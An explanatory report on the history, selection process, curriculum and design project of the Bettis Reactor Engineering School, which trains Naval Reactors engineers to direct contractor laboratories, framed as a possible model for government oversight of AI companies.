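# The Bettis Reactor Engineering School and government-directed training of naval nuclear engineers

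## What is the Bettis school, and why was it set up?

The Bettis Reactor Engineering School is a graduate-level course in reactor design, about six months long, at the Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory near Pittsburgh. The US government owns the laboratory and a private company runs it. Naval Reactors, the joint Navy and Department of Energy office that controls all nuclear propulsion in the US fleet, sends its new engineers there to prepare them to direct the companies that design and build the reactors. Some proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence would make AI companies contractors on a public project run by one or more governments. Officials in such a project would start in the same position as Naval Reactors in the late 1940s, because most of the people who understood the technology would work for other organizations. Could a similar school give these officials and the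 laboratories they oversee common safety standards?

### The office and its laboratories

Naval Reactors began in August 1948, when the Navy set up a nuclear power branch in its Bureau of Ships, which was responsible for ship design. The Navy chose Captain Hyman Rickover, an engineering officer who had run the bureau's electrical section during the war, to head the branch. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that Congress had put in charge of atomic energy in 1946, soon made Rickover head of a parallel branch of its own. The branches changed names several times, so this report calls all of them "Naval Reactors." Rickover stayed in charge until 1982. Naval Reactors is still part of both the Navy and the Department of Energy, which inherited the Commission's role.

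By law, the office is responsible for naval reactors from research and design through construction, operation and final disposal, and for choosing and training the people involved. There were 97 operating reactors in December 2024, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's official account (2025). The headquarters staff is small for such a job. Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990) reports that the Washington office had 359 people in 1980, including clerks and finance officers. Seventeen field offices monitored work at laboratories and shipyards, and the largest, in Pittsburgh, had 68 people.

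Bettis and the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory in Schenectady, New York, do most of the design work. Both are government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories. The government owns the site and equipment and pays for the work, while a company hires and manages the scientists and engineers. This lets the government use industrial skills without putting thousands of specialists on the civil service payroll, and change companies without losing the facilities. But it also means the contractor has most of the knowledge. Bettis and Knolls together now have nearly 8,000 staff, many times more than the headquarters that directs them.

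The reactors all follow one basic design, the pressurized-water reactor. Uranium atoms split in the core and give off heat. Pumps push water past the core through a sealed, all-welded loop, under enough pressure to stop the water from boiling. The hot water then passes through a steam generator, where its heat crosses a watertight boundary into a second loop. The water there is at lower pressure, so it boils, and the steam drives the turbines that turn the propeller and make the ship's electricity. Pumps then return the condensed steam to be boiled again. Because the two loops never mix, the radioactive material that the first loop picks up from corrosion and wear stays out of the turbines. No step needs air, so a nuclear submarine can stay under water for months. Designing such a plant takes nuclear physics, metallurgy, water chemistry, heat transfer, radiation shielding and a good deal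 of ordinary mechanical engineering, and the parts must all fit together inside a hull.

Westinghouse was the first company to run Bettis. The Naval Nuclear Laboratory, which now comprises Bettis, Knolls and two smaller sites, dates the start of operations there to 1948, while the official program account dates the contract to 1949. General Electric ran Knolls, at first as a general nuclear research laboratory, and took on a naval reactor study there in 1950. Other companies eventually replaced both firms. An undated Krell Institute notice for students seeking research placements lists Bechtel at Bettis and Lockheed Martin at Knolls. Bechtel must have arrived by 2004, because a government page from that year lists its subsidiary Bechtel Bettis as the operator of the Naval Reactors Facility, the program's site in Idaho.

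The two laboratories first came under one company in 2009. According to the Wikipedia article *Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory*, Bechtel won a new contract in September 2008 and began work the following February. This ended Lockheed Martin's separate role at Knolls. Fluor won the next contract in July 2018 and took over in October, and its subsidiary Fluor Marine Propulsion was still the prime contractor for both laboratories in December 2024. For about sixty years before 2009, then, headquarters directed two design laboratories run by different firms. That history is more relevant to a project with several AI companies than the present arrangement is.

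### Directing the engineering

Rickover's views on contractors came out of the war. The fullest account is *Nuclear Navy*, by the Atomic Energy Commission's historians, Hewlett and Duncan (1974), who wrote at Rickover's suggestion and with access to his files but kept control of their conclusions. They explain that the Bureau of Ships closely controlled design before the war, but wartime production convinced many of its senior officers that this was no longer practical. These officers thought shipyards and field installations should do most of the design and buying, while Washington issued directives, approved general plans and supervised. An officer would do technical work when young and management when older. The Atomic Energy Commission had gone further and let its laboratories largely define their own research programs.

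Rickover agreed that the design work had to be done in the field, but he thought the people in Washington still had to understand it. In the electrical section, he had let design and development move to contractors while keeping firm control of both, and he wanted to run the nuclear program the same way.

The nuclear engineer Steven Krahn calls the two approaches "technical direction" and "management oversight". Under technical direction, government engineers set the requirements and judge the engineering itself, while under management oversight, officials check how the contractor manages the work. If a steam generator leaked during testing, an official exercising management oversight would ask whether the laboratory had reported the leak, assigned someone to it and adjusted the schedule. An engineer exercising technical direction would also ask why the tube cracked, whether the explanation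 fit the metal and the water chemistry, and whether the design could be made reliable at all.

That example is close to what happened at Knolls. General Electric was developing a submarine reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which reacts dangerously with water. Its engineers built the steam generators with double-walled tubes and put mercury between the walls, so that mercury in the sodium or the steam would reveal a leak. In July 1955 traces of mercury appeared in the sodium of the land-based prototype. In August 1956 a full-power run of the plant in the submarine *Seawolf* produced two cracks in the steam piping and a leak in a superheater. Knolls managed makeshift repairs, and the ship went to sea on reduced power. By November 1956 Rickover had already decided to abandon sodium, having concluded that such plants were expensive to build, complicated to run, slow to repair and liable to long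 shutdowns after small faults. Meanwhile, the water-cooled plant from Bettis was working well in the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine.

An office confined to management oversight probably could not have made that decision. Each laboratory had a case for its own reactor, and somebody in the government had to weigh the two designs on their merits. Technical expertise also mattered in a smaller episode in 1955, when Francis McCune, a General Electric manager, proposed a joint study of reactors for surface ships with a firm of naval architects and a shipyard. A less expert customer might well have paid for the study, but Rickover called the proposal "political". It treated the reactor as one more component, to be developed later, and in his view offered no engineering idea that would make a lighter and cheaper plant possible.

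General Electric, however, thought Rickover was trying to replace a gifted and varied scientific team with engineering specialists who would work only on his projects. Competence alone did not settle these disputes. Hewlett and Duncan judge that Rickover had only limited success in imposing his principles at Knolls, even after years of argument, whereas he largely succeeded at Bettis. Trained engineers gave him only part of his control over the contractors. He also had the customer's money behind him and could threaten to move work from one laboratory to the other. In 1955 he seriously considered transferring a troubled Knolls project to Bettis. He kept it at Knolls despite his low opinion of the laboratory's performance, partly because he wanted a competitor to Westinghouse in water-cooled reactors.

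Technical direction also had a limit. According to Duncan, a field representative had to tell a contractor what was wrong but was forbidden to say how to fix it, because an engineer who did so would be taking over the contractor's job and relieving the company of its responsibility. The representative also had to make sure that things improved, and writing reports was not enough. The work therefore required someone who could recognize a bad solution when the contractor proposed one.

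Staff also needed technical knowledge for their work inside headquarters. Rickover paid little attention to rank and settled important questions in loud, unscheduled meetings, where anyone present could challenge anyone else, including him, on technical grounds. He took silence for agreement. Administrative staff did not attend. A person who could not follow the physics or the metallurgy had nothing to contribute, and this was as much a reason as the need to deal with contractors for Rickover to spend so much of the program's early effort on teaching.

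### From Oak Ridge to Bettis

In 1946 there were almost no reactor engineers to hire. The wartime bomb project had produced physicists and chemists who understood chain reactions, but reactor engineering barely existed as a subject. The Navy therefore sent Rickover and a small group to the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which had just opened a training school. The Naval Submarine League puts the group at five officers and three civilians, which matches the names in *Nuclear Navy*. They attended classes and also taught themselves by writing surveys of special materials, summaries of technical papers, and critiques of other people's reactor projects. Afterwards they toured laboratories around the country to test what they had learned.

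Rickover turned this into a method when three more officers, all with graduate degrees in naval construction, joined him in 1948. He gave them the same kind of assignments and added a course of private study. The written plan called for 854 hours at 16 hours a week, not counting field trips, which would have taken about a year alongside a full-time job. Hewlett and Duncan remark that the training was rigorous enough, but only for a handful of people.

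Rickover next turned to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which already taught naval officers ship design and marine engineering. In January 1949 two of his staff went there and found both the officers and the faculty interested in nuclear subjects. The visit led to a survey course in nuclear physics within the existing degree and, for selected graduates, an extra year of nuclear physics and engineering that began in June 1949. Rickover followed the students closely, checking that their theses would be of practical use to the program and using their reports to propose changes in the curriculum. Many of the early students went on to run projects at headquarters or to represent him in shipyards.

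MIT supplied officers, but Rickover also needed civilians, and few civilian engineers knew anything about reactors. He and Alvin Weinberg, the research director at Oak Ridge, planned a full-time school there that would teach more reactor technology and less nuclear physics than the 1946 course had. The Oak Ridge School of Reactor Technology took its first class in March 1950. The course lasted twelve months, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *75 years of science and technology*. Rickover picked most of the first twenty students himself. He had known several of them during the war, either on his staff or at the companies that made electrical equipment for the Navy. He also persuaded the Electric Boat Company to send two young engineers by arguing that it would probably build one of the first nuclear submarines, which it later did.

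Enrollment soon grew to 120. According to Hewlett and Duncan, 34 scientists and engineers completed the course under the sponsorship of Rickover's office in the first six years, along with 22 people from other parts of the Bureau of Ships and the naval shipyards and 60 employees of contractors. The government engineers thus trained alongside employees of the companies they would be directing, who made up slightly more than half of these 116 people. Because the school was a project of the Commission's whole reactor division and not just the naval branch, it also trained many engineers for the civilian nuclear industry.

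The Washington office also trained its staff. As the work grew in the early 1950s and people arrived without preparation, senior staff taught the juniors reactor theory, shielding and mathematics, and professors from nearby universities came in to lecture. There was even a course in nuclear terminology for clerks and secretaries.

It is uncertain when the school at Bettis joined this list. *Nuclear Navy*, which covers the years to 1962, has no index entry for it, and its summary of Rickover's training efforts includes the MIT program, the Oak Ridge school and the courses in the Washington office, but not Bettis. The best clue comes from Claytor (2007), *Admiral Rickover, A Personal Memoir*, a naval engineering officer's account of his seventeen years in the program. Richard Claytor came to Naval Reactors in 1956 and belonged to the school's seventh class, so that class met in 1956 at the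 earliest. If he attended within a year or so of arriving, and there were two classes a year, the first would have met around 1953 or 1954. One class a year would put the opening in 1950 or 1951, and a longer wait before he attended would make it later. The early or middle 1950s is the most reasonable guess, but it rests on one man's class number and on assumptions about when he attended and how often classes began.

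Like the courses at MIT and Oak Ridge, the school seems to have begun as a way to retrain people who were already engineers in nuclear work. Claytor, for example, had graduated from the Naval Academy in 1949, seven years before he joined the program. One likely attraction of Bettis was that it taught reactor design where the program was designing reactors. Oak Ridge had to serve an industry that had not yet chosen among several kinds of reactor, while the Navy was settling on one.

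The engineers' school is separate from the much larger system that trains sailors to run the plants, although that system also has origins at Bettis. According to the *History* of operator training from the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA, successor to the Bureau of Ships), the first crew of the *Nautilus* went to the laboratory for instruction in July 1952. The first formal Nuclear Power School opened in Connecticut in January 1956, with a pilot course for six officers and fourteen enlisted men. Operators learn to run a finished plant safely and to understand why it behaves as it does, while engineers at the Bettis school learn to design a plant, and so to judge other people's designs. The school still teaches this, and the Naval Postgraduate School's *Naval Reactors-Mechanical/Electrical Engineering Program*, a master's degree by distance learning, admits only people who have completed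 the Bettis school.

### Hiring graduates

A change in hiring made a permanent school necessary. For his first few years, Rickover recruited experienced people from the Navy, Oak Ridge and industry. Officers had to change posts every few years to be promoted, but Rickover held that nobody could master nuclear technology in a normal tour of duty. Some gave up their naval careers to stay with him, but most moved on. In his view, too many of the experienced civilians had worked in organizations where position and authority decided engineering questions, and headquarters found it very difficult to "re-educate" them.

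So he began to take students straight from college, mainly from the Naval Reserve Officers Training Corps, which prepares students at civilian universities for commissions in the Navy. In the first year he asked its professors to recommend their best people, and took about twenty of the roughly two dozen they recommended. Hewlett and Duncan date the change to 1956, and Duncan, writing alone, dates it to 1957. A former deputy manager of Naval Reactors, in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, places it around 1960, when the supply of volunteers from the MIT course dropped sharply. The dates probably differ because the graduates first arrived in 1956 or 1957, alongside the MIT officers, and became the main source of students once fewer officers volunteered.

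The former deputy manager recalls that candidates had to be in the top tenth of their engineering or science courses. Senior engineers interviewed each candidate, followed by Rickover, who approved every engineer. He refused to draft anyone, but good candidates who did not volunteer got a special briefing and a chance to reconsider. Those who accepted had to serve four or five years in the program. This obligation was part of the reason Rickover wanted young officers, because those who could not leave were more likely to adjust to the long hours and constant criticism. He called such recruits "unspoiled". He later took the same approach with his business staff, replacing experienced supply officers with new ones straight from basic training at the Navy's supply school.

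By around 1980, the period Duncan describes most closely, the policy had become a near-total ban on outsiders. Rickover would not take experienced people from elsewhere in the Navy, the Department of Energy, university faculties or private engineering firms. Duncan mentions three exceptions: a physicist who had already worked on the program for years as a contractor's employee, a lawyer who came for a few years to fight one complicated case, and a combat veteran from the State Department who handled some of the international work.

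Rickover's office hired only beginners, so it had to train its own experts. New engineers spent their first six months to a year in Washington, learning on the job and taking a short internal course, and then went to Bettis for six months. They could not state a preference for a permanent assignment until about halfway through the school, and Rickover made the decision based on what he thought the office needed. Project officers, who were each responsible for a whole reactor plant or class of ships, received no new people before this point because untrained engineers were of no use to them. Engineers who stayed could rise quickly through very different jobs. James Vaughan, for example, headed in turn the sections for valves, chemistry and radiation control, fuels and materials, and primary components before becoming deputy director.

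The policy gave the office continuity and a common way of working, but it also had drawbacks that the program's admirers tend not to mention. Recruiting depended on a small number of very good students, and the number of qualified candidates fell when the better universities dropped their officer training units. Rickover never had people to spare. Staff who have learned their engineering in one place, from their own seniors, will also find it harder to notice their seniors' mistakes. To compensate, Rickover relied on argument inside the office and on reports from rival sources, but most of the people arguing had been trained the same way. Hewlett and Duncan report a related complaint from outsiders that the program's influence had held back more imaginative kinds of reactor. They thought it was too early to judge, but doubted that the alternatives could have produced as many working plants.

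Careful selection and a school did not guarantee that newcomers absorbed what the office knew. At his infrequent meetings with section heads, Rickover would go through the program's mistakes. He complained that young engineers kept proposing changes to specifications and procedures without understanding why their predecessors had adopted them. He also complained that they forgot that sailors would run the plants at sea, with no engineer on board to ask.

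## What do its students study, and how are they tested?

Before starting a permanent job, a new headquarters engineer goes through interviews, an introductory course in Washington, the Bettis school, and short stays at a shipyard and a prototype. A prototype is a working reactor plant that the program uses to test designs and train operators. The preparation takes at least about a year, and the Bettis school takes up a third to a half of that time.

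### The interviews

Candidates can expect to spend the first 30 to 40 minutes on two to four main technical questions, mostly from calculus and physics, according to the U.S. Navy's 2018 recruiting brochure, *Naval Reactors Engineer*. In the 1990s, according to Krahn's *Naval Reactors (NR)*, candidates normally had three technical interviews, with senior people from different divisions. The interviewers had the candidate's college record but no set questions or formal criteria. They might ask the candidate to solve a calculus problem or explain a principle of thermodynamics, then move on to hobbies and world affairs, because the office did not want bookworms. Krahn ranks intelligence, forcefulness and common sense above the other qualities they looked for. The design engineers needed forcefulness because they would have to tell experienced contractors that their work was not good enough.

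The director still conducts the last interview and makes the final decision. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster*, the former deputy manager who collected the interviewers' written assessments in the early 1960s recalls that Rickover did not let the interviewers compare notes until all the assessments were in. Rickover usually followed their verdict. Three interviewers once approved a young officer stationed in Newport because he seemed dedicated to the Navy. Rickover found out that the officer spent his weekends selling stocks and bonds in Boston, and reprimanded all three interviewers.

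The submarine officer who wrote the foreword to Duncan's book was much more critical of Rickover's interviews. He thought Rickover used them to establish personal dominance, and pointed out that they rarely touched on nuclear engineering. Staff had already vetted every candidate Rickover saw, and the officer thought those Rickover rejected were as good as those he accepted. If so, most of the useful selection came from college grades and the technical interviews. Either way, Bettis could count on students who were already good at calculus and physics, and could set its pace accordingly.

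### Washington before Bettis

Around 1957, most officer engineers came through MIT, but Claytor went to Bettis. By about 1980, everyone worked in Washington before going to Bettis. The internal course in Washington lasted ten weeks. Duncan lists its subjects as nuclear reactions and reactor physics, plant operations, core materials, core design and construction, electrical and instrumentation systems, the primary and secondary fluid systems, water chemistry, radiological control, and reactor protection and safety. Engineers from the technical sections taught the course, and students had to pass examinations.

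These subjects match the way headquarters divided its work, with separate divisions for core materials, instrumentation and control, chemistry and radiological control, and reactor safety. An engineer who had spent three months in the valve division would learn from the course what concerned the chemists, and why a valve material that suited one division might cause problems for another. The course introduced students to an existing kind of plant, and they did the heavy calculation later, at Bettis.

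Later descriptions of the sequence give the same main stages but different lengths for them. One is in the *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), from a joint NASA and Navy study of how Naval Reactors manages safety. Another is an article from a shipyard's public affairs office, *Shipyard hosts Naval Reactors employees during two-week orientation program for new engineers* (Maxfield, 2024), which quotes a local Naval Reactors representative on the current curriculum. The most recent official version is the U.S. Navy's web page for applicants, *Naval Reactors Engineer*.

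| Period | Before Bettis | Bettis | After Bettis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1980 | 6–12 months in Washington, including a 10-week course | 6 months | Assignment | Duncan |
| 1990s | 6–12 months in Washington, including an introductory course | Length not given | 3 weeks at a prototype, 2 at a shipyard | Krahn |
| 2003 | Basic reactor course | 6 months | A further training series | *NNBE Progress Report* |
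| 2018 | 5-week officer school, 4–5 months in Washington, 2 weeks at a prototype | 6 months | Assignment | U.S. Navy brochure |
| 2024 | About a year in the program | 5 months | 2 weeks at a shipyard | Maxfield |
| Current | 5-week officer school, 9 weeks' instruction in Washington, 2 weeks at a training reactor | 6 months | About 3 weeks at a shipyard, then assignment with 6 months' further study | U.S. Navy web page |

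The stages before Bettis listed on the current web page add up to only sixteen weeks, but Maxfield's engineers started their training program about a year after joining. The sixteen weeks probably cover only formal instruction, not the ordinary office work around it. Engineers may also have to wait for the next class to begin.

Students seem to have gone to a prototype after Bettis in the 1990s, but before it by 2012. That year's edition of the U.S. Navy's *Naval Reactors Engineer* already had the same timetable as the 2018 brochure. Students who have watched a plant run will know what the equations refer to, while those who go afterwards can compare the plant's behavior with their calculations.

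### The subjects

Duncan's list of the subjects taught at Bettis comes from the school's 1978 curriculum book. The ten subjects were mathematics; applied nuclear physics; reactor theory; heat transfer and fluid flow; applied structural mechanics; reactor-plant dynamics, control and safeguards; radiological fundamentals and shielding design; engineering statistics; integrated reactor-plant development; and reactor and power-plant design. The Naval Postgraduate School, which gives credit for some of the courses, identifies five of them by their current numbers, and their titles have barely changed in more than forty years.

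BRES 200 is the mathematics course. Most of the other courses depend on it, because differential equations describe how neutrons spread through a core, how heat flows through metal and how a reactor's power changes over time. Nobody can solve these equations exactly for a real plant, so designers simplify them. An engineer reviewing a laboratory's calculation has to see which terms the designers dropped and whether keeping them would have changed the answer.

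Applied nuclear physics took up the first six weeks in Duncan's time. It deals with how likely a neutron that hits a nucleus is to split it, be absorbed by it or bounce off, which depends on the material and the neutron's speed. The later courses in reactor theory, reactor dynamics and shielding all required it.

Reactor theory uses those odds to account for all the neutrons in a core. Its central quantity is the multiplication factor, k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The chain reaction holds steady if k is exactly 1, dies away if k is below 1, and grows if k is above 1. Neutrons leak out through the surface of the core, so a small core, which has more surface for its volume, loses a larger share of them. This matters in a submarine, where space is short. The theory also predicts where in the core the power will be highest.

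Heat transfer and fluid flow, BRES 350, covers how to remove that power from the core. The heat the water carries away each second equals the mass of water flowing past in that second, times its heat capacity, times its rise in temperature. At the same power, halving the flow doubles the temperature rise. The hottest spots on the fuel limit the design, rather than the average. If a film of steam forms over one of them, heat passes through it poorly, and the metal underneath can overheat while the rest of the core is fine. The designer also has to provide cooling after shutdown, because fission products keep giving off heat after the chain reaction stops.

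Applied structural mechanics, BRES 340, covers whether the vessel, pipes and supports will hold. For a thin-walled cylinder, the stress around the wall is roughly the pressure times the radius divided by the wall thickness, so a vessel twice as wide needs a wall twice as thick to hold the same pressure. Temperature changes and battle add further stresses. Rickover (1979), in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, told a House subcommittee that the shock loads in naval design were far greater than the earthquake loads civilian plants had to allow for.

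BRES 360 is Reactor Dynamics, Control and Safeguards. "Safeguards" means protection against accidents, not the policing of nuclear material. The course covers how a plant behaves when conditions change. When a captain orders more speed, the turbines draw more steam, which takes more heat from the first loop, so the water returns to the core cooler. Cooler water is denser and slows neutrons down better, and slow neutrons split uranium more readily, so the power rises to match the demand without anyone moving a control rod. Rickover told the subcommittee that he wanted plants to handle expected changes in this way, without immediate action by the operator, and that naval plants had to change power much more rapidly than civilian ones. Students have to work out the limits of this natural stability and what the protection system must do beyond them.

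Each added layer of a shielding material lets through roughly the same fraction of the radiation that reaches it. If one layer lets through a tenth, two let through a hundredth, and removing the second multiplies the dose by ten. Rickover often faced pressure to trim the shielding to make ships smaller and lighter. He told the subcommittee that taking 100 tons of shielding out of a typical submarine would make it only 2% lighter but would raise the crew's exposure tenfold. An engineer who had not done such calculations might well have thought this a reasonable way to reduce weight.

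Students also study engineering statistics, although Rickover distrusted statistics as a basis for design. He said that his plants had to cope with the worst credible circumstances, not with average or probable ones. But engineers still had to draw conclusions from tests and samples. For example, Bettis designed a core for the Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania that was supposed to produce more usable nuclear fuel than it consumed. To find out whether it had, analysts examined 524 randomly chosen fuel rods and estimated the total for the whole core. According to Duncan, they found a gain of 1.39%, plus or minus 0.14 percentage points. The margin of error was about a tenth of the gain, so they could conclude that the core had bred fuel.

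The remaining subjects, plant development and plant design, combine the others, and the design course is now the project described below. The list has changed slightly over time. Krahn's list for the 1990s includes materials science and instrumentation and control, both of which had been topics in the Washington course in Duncan's day. Replies to Llewellyon (2012), a newly accepted applicant, in the web forum thread *Bettis Labs Education as a NR Engineer* also mention materials, along with a fairly new course in electrical engineering. The forum is weak evidence, but its mention of materials matches Krahn's list.

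The operators' school teaches many of the same subjects in different proportions. The U.S. Navy's *Naval Nuclear Power School Instructor* lists 86 hours for reactor dynamics and core characteristics, 46 for shielding and 115 for plant operations. Duncan's list for Bettis has no operations course. The schools still overlap in design, since the operators' 86-hour course includes designing a core to meet limits on power, temperature and radiation.

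### The workload and the tests

The school gave more than 560 hours of classes at an average of 25 hours a week, which comes to just over five months. Duncan's total leaves out conferences and final examinations, which would bring the stay closer to six. Maxfield's five months and the other sources' six could therefore describe much the same course, if Maxfield counts only the teaching and the others count the whole stay. Alternatively, the course may have become shorter.

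Each hour of lecture required two hours of outside work. If all 25 class hours were lectures, students worked 75 hours a week, or nearly eleven hours a day, seven days a week. On the same assumption, outside work over the whole course came to about 1,680 hours, almost twice the private study that Rickover had planned for his three new officers in 1948. Some classes were presumably not lectures, so the true figures may have been lower. Each subject usually met for four to six hours a week, in two-hour sessions, so a student took about five subjects at once.

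Operators also have a heavy workload. They spend 40 to 45 hours a week in class and another 10 to 25 studying, for a total of 50 to 70, according to NAVSEA's *Nuclear Power School*. Bettis students spent far less time in class and far more working on their own. This suits people who will check calculations, since most people learn where a calculation can go wrong by making mistakes themselves.

The school tested its students often and ended with a final examination. Those who passed received a certificate. Neither Duncan nor Krahn gives a failure rate for the school. Krahn puts academic failures in the operators' training at roughly 10%, even after strict selection, with officers failing less often than enlisted sailors. A lower rate at Bettis would not be surprising, since headquarters engineers come from a narrower pool than either group, but it would reflect the selection as much as the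 difficulty of the course.

### The design project

The final project required students to use all the methods on a single reactor, whereas written tests assess them separately. According to Krahn, students received performance specifications and designed a naval core to meet them. They did the mechanical design, the heat and flow calculations and the safety analysis, and the result had to meet Naval Reactors' normal safety requirements. The project therefore also taught the program's technical doctrine, meaning the methods, requirements and reasons that its engineers share and apply.

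Krahn gives as an example the requirement that the reactor must shut down safely even if one control rod is stuck fully withdrawn from the core. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pulling them out lets the chain reaction grow and pushing them in stops it. Under this rule, the other rods must be able to stop the reaction without the stuck one.

Checking this takes one more definition. Reactivity measures how far a core is from a steady chain reaction:

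reactivity = (k − 1) / k

Reactivity is zero when the multiplication factor k is 1, positive when the reaction is growing and negative when it is dying away. A core's excess reactivity is the reactivity it would have with every control rod withdrawn. A rod's worth is how much it lowers reactivity when fully inserted.

Suppose an invented core has an excess reactivity of 12% and six control rods worth 3% each. With all six rods in, the reactivity is 12 − 18 = −6%, and the reactor is shut down. With one stuck out, the reactivity is 12 − 15 = −3%. That gives a k of about 0.97, so each generation of neutrons is about 3% smaller than the last. The reactor stays shut down, so the design passes.

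If the same rods are used in a core with 16% excess reactivity, the reactivity with all six in is 16 − 18 = −2%, which still looks safe. With one stuck out, it is 16 − 15 = +1%, so k is about 1.01 and the chain reaction grows. This design fails, although it would pass any test in which all the rods worked.

A designer might want the extra 4% because excess reactivity gives a core its long life. The core needs this reserve because its fuel burns up, some fission products, particularly xenon, absorb neutrons, and hot water slows neutrons less well than cold water does. The reserve is largest when the core is cold and free of xenon, so the student has to apply the rule to that condition. If the student applied it to a hot core instead, the 16% core could pass. Five rods would stop the reaction, and the operators would think the shutdown was complete. But as the water cooled and the xenon decayed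 over the following days, the reactivity could rise above zero again and the reactor could restart on its own.

The student can repair the design in several ways, but each causes another problem. A seventh rod worth 3% would leave six working rods and a reactivity of −2%, but it would need its own drive mechanism and another opening in the pressure vessel, so the student would have to return to structural mechanics. Stronger rods would also work, as long as each was worth more than 3.2%. The student could use less fuel, but then the core might not last as long as the specifications require. Adding a neutron absorber that burns up along with the fuel would lower the excess reactivity at the start but make the core's behavior harder to predict later. In real cores, rods differ in worth and affect one another, so the designer has to test the case in which the rod worth the most sticks.

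The rule requires students to assume that a rod will jam, however unlikely that is. This reflects Rickover's preference for planning around the worst credible case rather than the probable one. An engineer who has had to redesign a core because of the rule is less likely to treat it as a formality when a laboratory later asks for an exception.

### Academic credit

Duncan mentions that some local universities accepted the school's certificate as credit toward a graduate degree. The Naval Postgraduate School now counts four Bettis courses (mathematics, structural mechanics, heat transfer and fluid flow, and reactor dynamics) as 16 of its own credit hours. It also accepts the project, BRES 370, in place of a master's thesis and gives it another 16 hours. A Bettis graduate then needs 16 more hours for a master's degree in mechanical engineering, usually four courses taken one at a time by distance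 learning. These courses are currently nanomaterials, vibration, finite element methods and machine learning for autonomous operations. A degree in electrical engineering takes seven further courses.

A second page on the program, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Naval Reactors*, gives the same terms in one place but stricter ones in another, where the project only "partially" replaces a thesis and the mechanical engineering student has to take five more courses. The stricter terms are probably left over from an earlier set of rules.

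Krahn calls the Bettis course a complete graduate curriculum in nuclear engineering. The Naval Postgraduate School rates it a little lower, placing the four courses at its 3000 level, while most of the remaining courses are at the 4000 level. It also leaves out nuclear physics, reactor theory and shielding, perhaps because it is fitting the Bettis work into degrees in mechanical and electrical engineering. An outside university thus treats about six months at Bettis as roughly half the coursework for a master's degree, plus the thesis. That is a lot of credit for six months, but the students work 75 hours a week.

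Naval Reactors does not require the master's degree. Finishing Bettis is enough to meet all of its educational requirements and to earn officers a Navy specialty code for reactor design.

### Prototype, shipyard and desk

In the 1990s, graduates of the school spent three weeks on shift work at a prototype, to get what Krahn calls a "feel" for a running reactor, and then two weeks at a shipyard. The shipyard visit is still part of the training. Maxfield describes five engineers who spent February 5–16, 2024, at Puget Sound Naval Shipyard in Washington State. They toured ships with the project managers, heard from the heads of the engineering departments, watched demonstrations of the work and tried some of it. Such a visit may raise practical questions that someone designing a core on paper has not considered, such as whether a welder can reach the joint.

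Engineers then start in a junior role under a supervisor, with six more months of required study, according to the U.S. Navy. The *NNBE Progress Report* says that after five years the office reviews their performance and offers the best of them the chance to stay as naval officers or civil servants. Krahn describes the first tour as a trial period, during which those who struggle get help and those who do not improve get no offer to stay. The Bettis certificate does not entitle an engineer to approve anything on behalf of Naval Reactors. That requires signature authority, which senior staff grant in stages after watching how the engineer handles real proposals.

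## Who attends, and how are the laboratories' own engineers trained?

Nearly all the school's students appear to be headquarters engineers. A few Bettis engineers may have joined them, but there is little evidence for this, and nothing suggests that Knolls ever sent anyone. Engineers at the laboratories mostly learn the program's standards on the job, by submitting their work to the school's graduates for approval. Naval Reactors also decides what training contractors' employees must have for certain jobs.

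### The students

Claytor, Duncan and Krahn all describe the students as government engineers preparing for work at headquarters. The *NNBE Progress Report*, by NASA (2003) and the Navy, says the purpose of the six months at Bettis is to ensure that "all personnel have an equivalent understanding of nuclear engineering." "All personnel" almost certainly refers only to headquarters engineers, because the phrase comes in a passage about how headquarters selects them. Out of context, it might include contractors, especially as the report uses one abbreviation for both the government office and the whole program.

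According to Wikipedia, however, Bettis engineers are also allowed to attend. This is plausible because the classes meet where they work, their colleagues do much of the teaching, and government engineers had already trained alongside contractors' employees at Oak Ridge. But even if Bettis engineers are allowed to attend, that does not mean many of them do.

The arrangements for university credit do not establish whether contractor employees attended the school. The Naval Postgraduate School describes its students from Bettis as naval officers and civilian employees of Naval Reactors, and a coordinator at Naval Reactors must nominate each of them. This is only weak evidence against contractor students, because a Navy university might not have admitted them anyway. Duncan's remark that "local" universities gave credit for the certificate is slight evidence that contractor employees did attend.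 Headquarters engineers left after six months, so credit at a Pittsburgh university would have been more useful to people who worked at the laboratory. But Duncan may have meant universities near Washington. People replying to Llewellyon in the 2012 forum thread said that Penn State and Old Dominion University also gave credit, but did not say who used it.

The laboratories' recruiting gives a better reason to doubt that many of their engineers attend. A free course that counts for about half the classes in a master's degree would clearly appeal to applicants. Yet the Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Associate Nuclear Engineer and Physicist*, a job notice for engineers who will work at shipyards, lists tuition assistance and about a year of job-specific training but doesn't mention the school. In an older recruiting text, Bettis invited staff to learn to operate a reactor at the Navy's Nuclear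 Power School or to take an advanced degree at night.

In another forum thread, *Bettis Reactor Engineering School (BRES) Info* (bevans, 2017), a student considering a job at headquarters wrote that the school was exclusively for Naval Reactors engineers. Someone who had once worked at Bettis replied that they did not remember a school there. Neither had attended, so the exchange is weak evidence, but a former Bettis worker would probably have heard of the school if colleagues had regularly left their work for five or six months to attend it.

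None of these accounts mentions a student from Knolls. A Knolls engineer would have had to move to Pittsburgh for half a year and, before 2009, study under another company's staff. Some may have done so, but the program's publications don't show whether any did.

Class sizes are also uncertain. Maxfield's five graduates at Puget Sound in 2024 may not have been a whole class, since the U.S. Navy sends some graduates to a shipyard in Virginia. The size of headquarters, about 300 engineers in 2003, gives a rough check. To keep its numbers steady, headquarters would have had to hire 60 engineers a year if they stayed five years on average, or 20 if they stayed fifteen. With two classes a year, each class would have had 10 to 30 students. The lengths of stay and the number of classes are guesses, but the classes must have been small.

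### The teachers

The school had only a small permanent staff in Krahn's time. Working engineers and scientists from the laboratory taught most of the courses, which kept the material up to date, and some lecturers came from headquarters. The laboratories had taught government people from the beginning, and their staff did most of the training of the first crews of the *Nautilus* and the *Seawolf*. By 2003 headquarters also often asked them for courses on technical subjects and on how to trace the causes of an accident.

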